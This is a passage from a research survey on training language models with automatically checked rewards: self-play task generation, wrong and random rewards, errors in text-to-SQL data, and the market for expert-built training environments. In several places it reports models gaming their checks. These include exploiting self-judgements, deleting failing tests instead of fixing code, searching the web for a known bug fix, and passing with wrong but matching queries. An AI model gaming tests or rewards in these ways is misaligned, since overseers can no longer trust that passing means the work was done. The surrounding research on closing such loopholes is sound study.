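The methods so far still start from problems that people or their programs wrote. Several systems remove this input as well. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model both sets the tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model can then practise three kinds of task:

- predict the output from the program and the input
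- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that fits several inputs and outputs.

Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns every second number, starting with the first. For the input [5, 2, 9, 1], the interpreter returns [1, 5], which becomes the reference answer. If the task is to find an input that gives [1, 5], then [5, 1, 3] is also correct, and the interpreter can confirm this by running the program. The model can't reward itself for a shared mistake, because the answer comes from running the code. It also gets a reward for setting tasks it can solve only some of the time.

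R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model without an interpreter to supply the answers. One copy, the challenger, writes problems, and the other, the solver, answers them and learns from its own majority answers, as in TTRL. The challenger gets the most reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree, and loses reward for repeating itself. This keeps the problems from becoming too easy or impossible, but it also steers the challenger towards problems where the majority answer is least trustworthy. When ten out of ten attempts agree, the answer is probably right, but the challenger gets little reward. It gets the most when only five agree, and the solver then trains on an answer that half its attempts contradict.

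CPMobius, from February 2026, calls the two models coach and player and rewards the coach according to how the player's performance changes. The coach's reward therefore depends on whether the problems help the player, which can't be judged from their difficulty alone. But measuring performance requires a test, and if that test has known answers, people probably supplied them.

These systems use few or no problems written by people, but they still rely on human work. In Absolute Zero, people provide the interpreter, the three task types and a seed program, though the seed can be trivial. In R-Zero, they write the instructions to the challenger and the program that compares answers. They also choose the subject and the form of the answers, which largely determines what the model can learn. Above all, they provide the base model, which can write programs and mathematics problems because it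 was trained on many that people wrote.

Some mathematical tasks need no reference answers either. Finding a formula whose derivative is a given function is hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing its derivative with the function at a few points. Ordinary text can also supply answers. Some methods have the model reason about what comes next in a document and reward it when it predicts the actual next words. These methods still need text written by people, but nobody has to label it.

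The 2026 evidence suggests that checks outside the model remain useful in training for longer than majority answers. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. The model judged its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Around step 200 its judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and its success on the puzzles kept rising. The success rate of an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% to above 80%. But this is only one arithmetic game, and a program could have checked the solutions perfectly. He and colleagues did not test R-Zero or CPMobius in the same way. Their theory suggests that R-Zero's majority answers carry the same risk as TTRL's, although a steady supply of new problems might delay the collapse or bring in more wrong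 answers.

### What the model has to learn beforehand

The experiments with one problem and with majority answers worked much better on some models than on others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for the reason by testing Qwen and Llama models in three settings:

- **Few problems:** the training set contains only eight problems, chosen at random from different levels of difficulty.
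- **Wrong answers:** the researchers replace a share of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer.
- **No reference answers:** the reward comes from majority voting or from the model's confidence.

Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B mastered its training set in 302 steps, and by then its MATH500 accuracy had risen by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct mastered its set in only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama needed at least 512 problems to make useful progress on new ones. Without reference answers, only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved, and only with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. The confidence reward failed in every case.

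Rahman and colleagues think that models that master the training set quickly are memorizing answers. They had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct attempt supported its answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's attempts were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain its poor results.

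The models' different starting points may explain part of the contrast. The Qwen models had only been pretrained, while the Llama model could already follow instructions and present an answer. Rewarding only the correct answer format had raised the same Qwen math model's MATH500 accuracy by about 29 points, nearly as much as it gained here from eight problems. Llama had less room for this kind of improvement.

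A second experiment avoids that difficulty by training a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Base, in different ways. The researchers pretrained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned each on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. They then ran reinforcement learning on every version in the three settings. In the noisy setting, 70% of the answers were wrong.

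With eight problems or majority answers, only the versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces made substantial progress. Fine-tuning on final solutions was not enough, even after the extra pretraining. The extra pretraining greatly increased the benefit of the traces, and the version with both did best in all three settings. With mostly wrong answers, the traces alone did not help. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama did not improve in any setting, despite extensive earlier fine-tuning.

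Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model must be fine-tuned on explicit reasoning to generalize from weak supervision. Their evidence supports this only for one small Llama model in mathematics. It can't be a general rule, since their Qwen models learned from eight problems without this fine-tuning, presumably because pretraining had already supplied something similar.

This recipe also needed many more answers than those to the eight problems. To find suitable problems, the researchers sampled 16 attempts at every problem in a larger pool and removed those the model always or never solved, which required knowing all the answers. They also kept a reasoning trace for fine-tuning only if its final answer was correct, so the version of Llama that could learn from eight answers had first trained on solutions to 43,500 problems whose answers someone had already checked.

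## What wrong answers in the training data cost

A model's majority answers are sometimes wrong, and so are the answers people supply. The fourth premise of the case against human teaching is that such errors do little harm. If that is true, developers could collect reference answers cheaply and skip most of the checking. The best-known evidence for the premise comes from experiments in which a model improved despite deliberately wrong rewards.

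### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH500, several times with GRPO, using a different reward rule each time. In the wrong-answer version, they kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded an attempt only if it matched that wrong answer. In another version, each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contained.

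| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with wrong answers raised accuracy by more than four fifths as much as training with correct ones. Shao and colleagues attributed this to what the model had learned in pretraining. About 65% of its solutions contained Python code, which it couldn't run, so it predicted the output instead. Its accuracy was 61% when it did this and 28% when it didn't. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90%. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

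The same opening sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama and OLMo models had no useful habit of this kind, and most of them either gained little from wrong or random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

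Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability. Without clipping, GRPO's positive and negative advantages should cancel out. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, so for a token at 0.85 they are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops upward updates to this token, but it does stop downward ones at 0.68. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, though some runs still improved by luck.

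*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this, reporting that clipping happens too rarely to provide a learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treats the question as open. Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments with random and wrong rewards and attributed much of the gain to memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The choice of training problems matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards helped Qwen when the prompts were mathematical but did little when they came from everyday conversations.

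### Re-checking the "incorrect" answers

Zhu and Kang went back to the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. They looked at 20 at random and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several correct answers, of which the reference gave only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognize a correct answer in a different form. They then re-checked the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer to each problem, starting from the problem and its reference answer.
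2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list.
3. If the program found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the answer was equivalent to anything on the list.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of the results by hand, added any kinds of mistake they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the answers and kept 12,769. Some of the removed answers may have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro could have put a wrong answer on its list. Removing those would only have made the set smaller, whereas leaving in a correct answer would have spoiled the experiment. The first look found 8 out of 20. If the true rate were 16.4%, the chance of finding at least that many would be about 1 in 100, so the re-check may have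 missed some correct answers.

### Training on answers that were really wrong

Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned-up wrong answers. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH500, 10.0 on the AIME tests and 8.5 on AMC, another American school competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It still beat the original model with a single attempt per problem, but fell up to 6.1 points behind it with several.

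The wrong answers were easy for the model to learn because it had generated them itself. During training, it received about two and a half times as much reward with them as with correct answers. Its solutions also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

Real datasets are rarely all wrong, so the researchers also trained on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. With 10% wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct answers alone. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, reaching 9.8 points at 100%. Every share they tested lowered accuracy, though a developer might reasonably accept a 1.5-point drop if checking the answers were expensive enough.

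They also tried five newer algorithms, including DAPO, on training data with half the answers wrong. None did consistently better than plain GRPO on the same data, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five, PGFC, corrects the updates for a known rate of error, and the researchers gave it the true rate. But PGFC assumes that errors are random, and these errors followed the model's own mistakes.

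### What is left of the original claim

The claim that wrong answers work nearly as well as right ones does not hold. In the original experiment, models trained on wrong answers scored 5 points lower on MATH500 than models trained on right ones. With the correct answers hidden among the wrong ones removed, the gap was 9 points. The two gaps come from separate training runs, so the difference between them only roughly measures how much the hidden correct answers had helped.

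Shao and colleagues had suggested two reasons why wrong answers might help. Many of them were close to the truth, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound, and the model has to state an answer properly to match any answer at all. The new results fit the second explanation well. However, the reward for form also did much better in Zhu and Kang's runs, trailing correct answers by less than 9 points, compared with 15 in the original experiment. Removing the hidden correct answers therefore can't be the only reason that wrong answers lost their lead over the reward for form.

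The finding about random rewards stands, because Zhu and Kang did not test it. Their "random annotations" were arbitrary whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 used as reference answers, and an attempt earned a reward only if it matched the number. Training on them left the model 7 to 28 points worse than before. The finding that Qwen responds differently from Llama and OLMo also stands.

Shao and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. They revised their abstract in February 2026, a month before the re-check came out. In the new version they leave out the 24.1-point gain from wrong answers, lead with random rewards, and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the ICML 2026 conference still lists incorrect rewards among those that can appear to help, and does not mention the re-check.

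### Random errors and shared errors

Other experiments support a limited version of the premise. If a verifier accepts a share a of wrong attempts and rejects a share r of right ones, and the errors are otherwise random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong attempts is

```
1 - a - r
```

With no errors this is 1. If 40% of all rewards are flipped at random, it is 0.2, so the updates are weaker but still point the right way on average. At 50% it is zero and the model learns nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, against 75.9% with no flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

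Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with Zhu and Kang's results by distinguishing two kinds of error. Flipping the reward on a question rewards every wrong answer the model gives, while a wrong reference answer taken from the model rewards only one mistake, which the model already tends to make. The distinction is sensible, but the measured losses are closer than the opposing conclusions suggest. Lv's flips lowered the MATH500 score by nearly 4 points, and Zhu and Kang's mixture, in which half the answers were wrong, lowered it by a little over 3.

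Errors that the model can reliably trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also describe, planted a fault that rewarded any response containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. By contrast, a set of weak programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

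### Expert corrections to database queries

Human errors are usually neither random nor copied from the model. Zhu and Kang studied them in text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question from ordinary language into SQL, the standard database language. Each item in BIRD, a widely used dataset for this task, has a question, a database, notes on the subject and a reference query written by a person. A program runs the model's query and the reference query and rewards the model if the results match.

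Zhu and Kang drew 600 items from BIRD's training set. One author proposed corrections to each faulty item until a second author approved one. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected versions, on test questions that another group, Arcwise, had corrected. PGFC did not reliably help here either.

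The same research group then audited about 2,500 items. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong, as were 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes. At least one error appeared in 61.1% of items. One question was how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query looked for more than 10 likes, and it counted a user once for every such tweet.

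Models learn this kind of mistake. Thirty of the test problems required removing duplicates before counting, and a model trained on the uncorrected data removed them correctly in only five.

An expert first examined each item against a checklist, then read a report by a reviewing program based on OpenAI's o3 and drafted a correction. A second expert investigated the item from scratch and checked the draft. Of the first drafts, 16.2% failed this check, and some items took four rounds. Three experts met to settle the five cases where the first two could not agree. Finally, a program confirmed that each corrected query returned a non-empty result that differed from the original query's.

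The o3 reviewer could not have done this alone, because it found only 24.5% of the errors, though 90.6% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may find more.

Zhu and Choi do not report the hours or cost of the experts' work. Two experts examined every item, for a total of at least 5,000 examinations. If each took ten minutes, the first round alone would have taken more than 800 hours. The corrected set is about a quarter the size of BIRD's full training set, so the experts produced a useful set without correcting everything.

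### Why matching results can hide a wrong query

Even with a correct reference query, the usual reward can accept a wrong query that happens to return the same result. Suppose a bookshop wants a customer's average spending per order. The right query adds up the prices of the books in each order and averages the totals. A wrong query averages the prices of the books. If the customer has placed two orders, each for a single book, at $10 and $20, both queries return $15. If the first order had also included a $6 book, the right query would return $18 and the wrong one $12.

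Two queries that return the same results on the training database may return different results when the tables hold other data. Zhu and Choi found this exact mistake in training, on a database where each of the customer's orders happened to contain one item. To measure how common such matches were, they used VeriEQL, which searches for small databases on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, it found such a database for 32.8% of the rewarded queries, and this share did not fall as the model improved.

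That figure only approximates the share of useless queries. Two queries can differ on a database that is possible but would never arise in the business concerned. VeriEQL also checked only tables with up to two rows, so it could miss differences that appear only with more rows.

Matching can also reject a correct query. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, the reference query returns one particular pair, so a model that returns a different pair gets no reward. For such questions, the experts rewrote the reference to return all the papers and accepted any two of them.

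### Clean data and the new reward

The group's system, ReViSQL, combines the corrected data with a changed reward. A query whose result matches the reference result still gets 1, or 0.8 if VeriEQL finds a database on which the two queries give different results. The reduction is small because VeriEQL is sometimes unreliable. The model also loses 0.1 for not turning the notes into requirements early in its reasoning, and another 0.1 for not checking them at the end. Zhu and Choi added these penalties because the model had been ignoring the notes, for example by counting recipes with a little sodium as sodium-free when the notes required zero.

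Zhu and Choi trained several versions of Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table gives accuracy with one answer per question. The first column of scores is for test questions with their original ambiguities, and the second is for corrected questions. Some figures are calculated from the differences they report.

| Training data and reward | Original questions | Corrected questions |
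| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Original data, new reward | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Corrected data, ordinary reward | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Corrected data, new reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Correcting the data raised scores by 17.1 and 13.9 points when the new reward was used both before and after the correction. The new reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points when the data was already corrected. Part of this smaller gain may come from the prompt, because the version with the new reward also had extra instructions about using the notes. Training on the original data left the model worse than it was before training, even though that set was almost four times as large as the corrected one. A model that already writes good queries has little left to learn about the format, and copying errors can make it much worse.

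Members of the same group had helped correct the test questions, so a model trained on their corrections might score well partly by learning their conventions, such as how to treat ties. But this can't explain the whole gain. In a separate experiment with a Qwen model and the ordinary reward, the corrected data also raised accuracy by 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider2, a different benchmark.

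People score 92.96% on BIRD. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReViSQL scored 93.0% on the original questions when it wrote 16 queries for each and chose one from the largest group with matching results. This cost $0.56 per question. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which had no such training, scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven or eight times as much. ReViSQL's lead over people is a small fraction of one question on a test of 498, and the human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so it is safer to say that ReViSQL matched people than that it beat them.

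Zhu and Choi examined 64 of the system's remaining failures and judged that 44 involved questions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or the county. The reference query used the county, and the model chose the city. More training on correct SQL would not settle this, so someone has to decide which meaning is intended before the reference answer can be right.

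## What people are still paid to do

Paying people to decide what a question means and what counts as a right answer has become a large business. OpenAI paid InstructGPT's contractors mostly to write and rank responses. Developers now also buy environments, which combine a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a check that scores the result. Human labour may have moved from writing answers to writing tasks and checks, or this may be a passing stage, since models have begun to build environments themselves.

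### Making one environment

For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts of this work from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies around the start of 2026. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data suppliers, describes much the same process. In one of its examples, a boss asks for a meeting to be arranged with someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to work out from old messages who the person is, find a free time in the calendar and book the trip.

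Someone first has to choose such a task, which should resemble real work and must be hard enough to teach the model something. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that knowing the field and being good at prompting models mattered more for this than knowing machine learning. Developers therefore hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers, usually for at least three months, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

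Engineers then build the software. The Shanghai task needs a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does, even if the designers didn't expect it. The system must also return to its starting state after each attempt and keep each attempt's data separate, since thousands may run at once. Some suppliers buy the emails and records of bankrupt companies to make the contents realistic. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. A model can write much of the code, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that the usual result is "a buggy website which isn't useful".

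The reference solution and the check come next. If the task were to enter invoices in an expenses system, a program could compare the amounts and dates with the correct ones. For the Shanghai trip, a check that only confirmed the model had sent an email would miss a wrong recipient or a missing attachment. Scoring whether the schedule would suit both people is harder still. Experts break such requirements down into a rubric, which for some tasks has 40 or 50 criteria and occasionally more than 100. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that people still produced most rubrics, though a few companies were trying to have models write them.

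Testing the task on models is largely automatic. Because RLVR needs some successes to learn from, buyers often want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be very hard or impossible. One way to find out which is to have another expert attempt it without seeing the solution.

The last step is to close loopholes, which the people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently named as their top quality concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search the web for the answer, or look up a later version of the code in which a programmer has already fixed it. The builders have to block that route and run the models again. One founder said that this takes "many many iterations". Another said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, partly because some contractors quietly use language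 models to do the work.

### Prices and pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees and Kourabi and Patel give these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A copied website can hold hundreds of tasks, so the software may add little to the price of each. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 per task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Coding environments usually hold a single task, but they are cheap to set up. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on Chinese AI developers, cites reports of more than $1 million per environment at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is far more than the other figures and may refer to software bundled with many tasks.

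A task also costs money to train on. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders of the environment company Mechanize estimated this from the price that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model:

```
500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run
$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task
```

Mechanize argues that nobody should spend $2,400 training on a task that cost $100 to make, because a poor task wastes the computing. In August 2025 it predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and would have full-time experts make tasks instead of generating them automatically. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its post ends with a recruitment notice. The $2,400 estimate uses a retail price for computing and assumes attempts five times as long as those Mechanize was seeing at the time. The principle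 is sensible, but the prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower than Mechanize had predicted.

Experts' pay is harder to establish than the price of their work. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), summarizing the magazine *Rest of World*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours, such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profits. Chinese buyers pay suppliers 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of real user behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex piece of work, according to 硅星人. The gap between the two sets of figures is not the suppliers' profit, because the figures cover different products and suppliers also pay for checking, software and failed tasks.

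### How large the market is

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported from financial documents that the company's gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. A Chinese summary of the same report, by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"*, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would be roughly $410 million in six months. (The summary describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which is a mistake.)

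Mercor has kept growing since then. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced a new round of investment, Mercor's chief executive says that more than five million experts belong to the company's network. That number does not show how many of them work regularly.

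The other figures are less precise. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation companies. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

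On August 5, 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the number from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. Sales data for individual companies is too incomplete to check the total, though Mercor got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers.

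Lambert puts the number of environments used to train agents (models that act through software) at about a million. He gives this round number on a lecture slide and does not separate environments made by people from those made by models. At $200 to $2,000 each, a million handmade tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. The largest developers could afford that, so cost alone does not rule out that people made most of the million. But automatic methods can now supply tasks in similar numbers.

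### Environments that models build

Software development was the easiest place to start because programmers had already written problems, solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to code, from GitHub. A model wrote the instructions for installing each project. A program then ran the project's tests before and after the change, and kept the task only if the change fixed at least one failing test and broke none. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each codebase by adding bugs to working code and keeping those that make an existing test fail.

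Four papers from the second half of 2026 extend automatic generation to other kinds of work. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns published scientific code into data-analysis tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), models generate whole websites for an agent to use. *T1* (2026) covers tasks an agent carries out by typing commands, and *CrossEnv* (2026) covers tasks that span several software tools.

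| Project | Output | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *POSEIDON* | 97,659 tasks from 7,110 collections of code | Three reviewers all approved 95.5% of a sample of 600 |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | 500 websites with 6,842 tasks | 48.6% of tasks were possible before repair, 94.8% after |
| *T1* | 15,000 tasks | A model accepted 39%, rejected 39% and found 22% borderline before repair |
| *CrossEnv* | 51,566 candidate tasks in 100 environments | All 100 reference solutions sampled from the retained tasks earned full marks |

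The unchecked websites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, missing buttons or prices that differed between pages. More than half of the tasks were impossible, so an agent trained on them would have received a failing score however well it behaved.

In *POSEIDON*, automatic repair recovered 49.4% of the tasks that failed the first inspection. One model writes a task by running the scientists' program, or part of it, and recording the output as the reference answer. A second model from a different company looks for faults and suggests changes, for up to three rounds. If the sample of 600 is typical, roughly 4,400 of the finished tasks still have a fault that would lead at least one reviewer with doctoral training to reject them.

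Handmade tasks are not necessarily better. 硅星人 notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, after examining 138 of its problems and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. Those 138 may not have been typical of the rest, but their faults and the errors experts found in the SQL data make it unsafe to assume that human work sets a high standard.

Automatic generation is also cheap. Building the environments for *CrossEnv* took about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, which would cost six cents at the token price Mechanize used. That excludes writing the tasks and rejecting bad ones. Even if those steps multiplied the cost a hundredfold, a task would cost $6, while most handmade tasks cost at least $200.

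### What the automatic checks miss

Most of these checks show that a task runs and that its solution earns the reward. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), for example, keeps an environment only if the reference solution gets full marks on the generated tests. The same model writes the solution and the tests, so it can make the same mistake in both. If it left out the requirement that the person in Shanghai also be free, its solution would book a trip at the wrong time and its tests would accept it. A person who had arranged such trips would probably notice the missing requirement.

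Models also have trouble writing difficult tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that tasks a model writes in one go are often easy for models of similar ability, even when the wording is complicated. It therefore reverses the usual order by planning the solution before writing the task. *T1* makes tasks harder in stages by adding steps to the solutions of earlier ones. Neither method ensures that the tasks are useful to anyone.

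The most successful projects get their realism from material that people produced for other reasons. *POSEIDON* used only code that came with scientific data and a published paper, and that at least 20 GitHub users had starred. The scientists had already chosen the question and the method. *Fara-1.5* (2026) built six simulated services, such as email and a calendar, starting from recordings of people using such software. A model then proposed tasks, guided by a few human-written examples.

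Other systems need less human input. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model starts from keywords and writes programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model takes a scenario, lists ten things a user might want, and writes the database and code to support them. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), models write tasks for copied websites and the programs that check them. These methods can produce practice in reasoning and in using software, but they have no obvious source for knowledge that professionals rarely write down, such as why an accountant would query one invoice and let another through.

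Tasks from both sources improve models. Mercor reports that training a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its score on 480 separate tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Fine-tuning a much smaller Qwen model on a stronger model's successful attempts at the *POSEIDON* tasks raised its score on a biology coding test from 46.8% to 51.9%, and on a harder scientific coding test from 3.1% to 9.2%. These results do not show which kind of task is better, because the models, tests and training methods all differed. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on each kind, with the same amount of computing.

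### Why spending cannot settle the matter

Mercor's revenue combines several products. Its experts write tasks and checks, grade models' answers and build tests for finished models. Only some of this work supports RLVR, and the published accounts do not list that part separately, so Mercor's growth does not prove that training needs more human work than ever.

Total spending on experts can also rise while the human work behind each training task falls. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 tasks from experts one year at $1,000 each. The next year it buys 150,000 at the same price and generates another 850,000 automatically for very little. Its spending on experts rises from $100 million to $150 million, but the expert cost per task falls from $1,000 to $150. Someone who saw only the suppliers' revenue would conclude that the developer had become more dependent on people.

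Suppliers' revenue also leaves out human work that AI companies do in-house. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and *The data industry is still immature* reports that researchers at Chinese companies make many environments by hand because they find the ones on sale poor. Some of the money that suppliers do receive for human data doesn't buy human work. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of Chinese suppliers, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through a chain of subcontractors until each item earned only 1.5 to 3 yuan. Only the first 5% of the data was carefully labelled, and the rest was padding. Buyers have responded by training test models on each supplier's data and permanently dropping suppliers whose data does not help.

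The suppliers' own plans give mixed evidence on whether human labour has moved or is shrinking. When Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had copied hundreds of business applications, Foody wrote that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Mercor's experts write the tasks and checks, and Deeptune supplies the software (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). This fits the view that labour has moved, though Foody was promoting the purchase. But Mercor also expects direct costs, such as contractors' pay, to fall from 67% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 44% in 2030, which would raise its gross margin from 33% to 56%. Some of that fall could come from selling the same tasks to several customers, and some from replacing experts with models.

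How environments are made is better evidence of what people are still paid to do than revenue is. Where people have already recorded a problem and its solution, as in published code, models can now build and check many tasks, and people only need to inspect samples. Where success depends on a professional's judgement, experts still choose the tasks and write most of the criteria. The claim that labour has moved therefore holds for current professional tasks but is already out of date for much of coding. How long it remains true elsewhere depends on whether models learn to write criteria that experts would accept. Counting the hours experts spend on each usable task would show whether this is happening, but the reports on this market give prices and revenue instead.

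## Where the methods work and where they do not

The fifth premise of the case against human teaching is that a program can check most of what people want from language models. Whether that is true varies by kind of task, because training on checked attempts works well only under four conditions:

1. Checking an attempt is cheap.
2. An attempt can pass only by doing the task.
3. The model already succeeds some of the time.
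4. The check covers what users care about.

A task can have an objective result and still be unsuitable if checking each attempt takes too long, because training needs so many attempts. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had needed an hour of laboratory testing, a single machine would have taken about 600 years to test them all.

A model rewarded for passing tests can delete a failing test instead of repairing the program. Locking the test files prevents this. A model can also repair the program with code that nobody else can maintain. Users want maintainable code, but these tests don't measure maintainability, so catching this problem requires another kind of evaluation.

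| Kind of task | Cheap to check? | Does passing require doing it? | Does the model sometimes succeed? | What the check leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Depends on the theorem | Insight into why it is true |
| Mathematics with definite answers | Yes | Mostly, though guesses can pass | Usually | The quality of the reasoning |
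| Programming | Yes, once tests exist | Depends on the tests | Usually | Readability and upkeep |
| Updating business records | Yes, once a simulation exists | Mostly | Often | Most of the conversation |
| Written proofs | Moderately, with a model as judge | Depends on the judge | Often, for strong models | Elegance |
| Medicine and professional work | Moderately, with a model and a rubric | Depends on the judge | Usually | Whatever the rubric omits |
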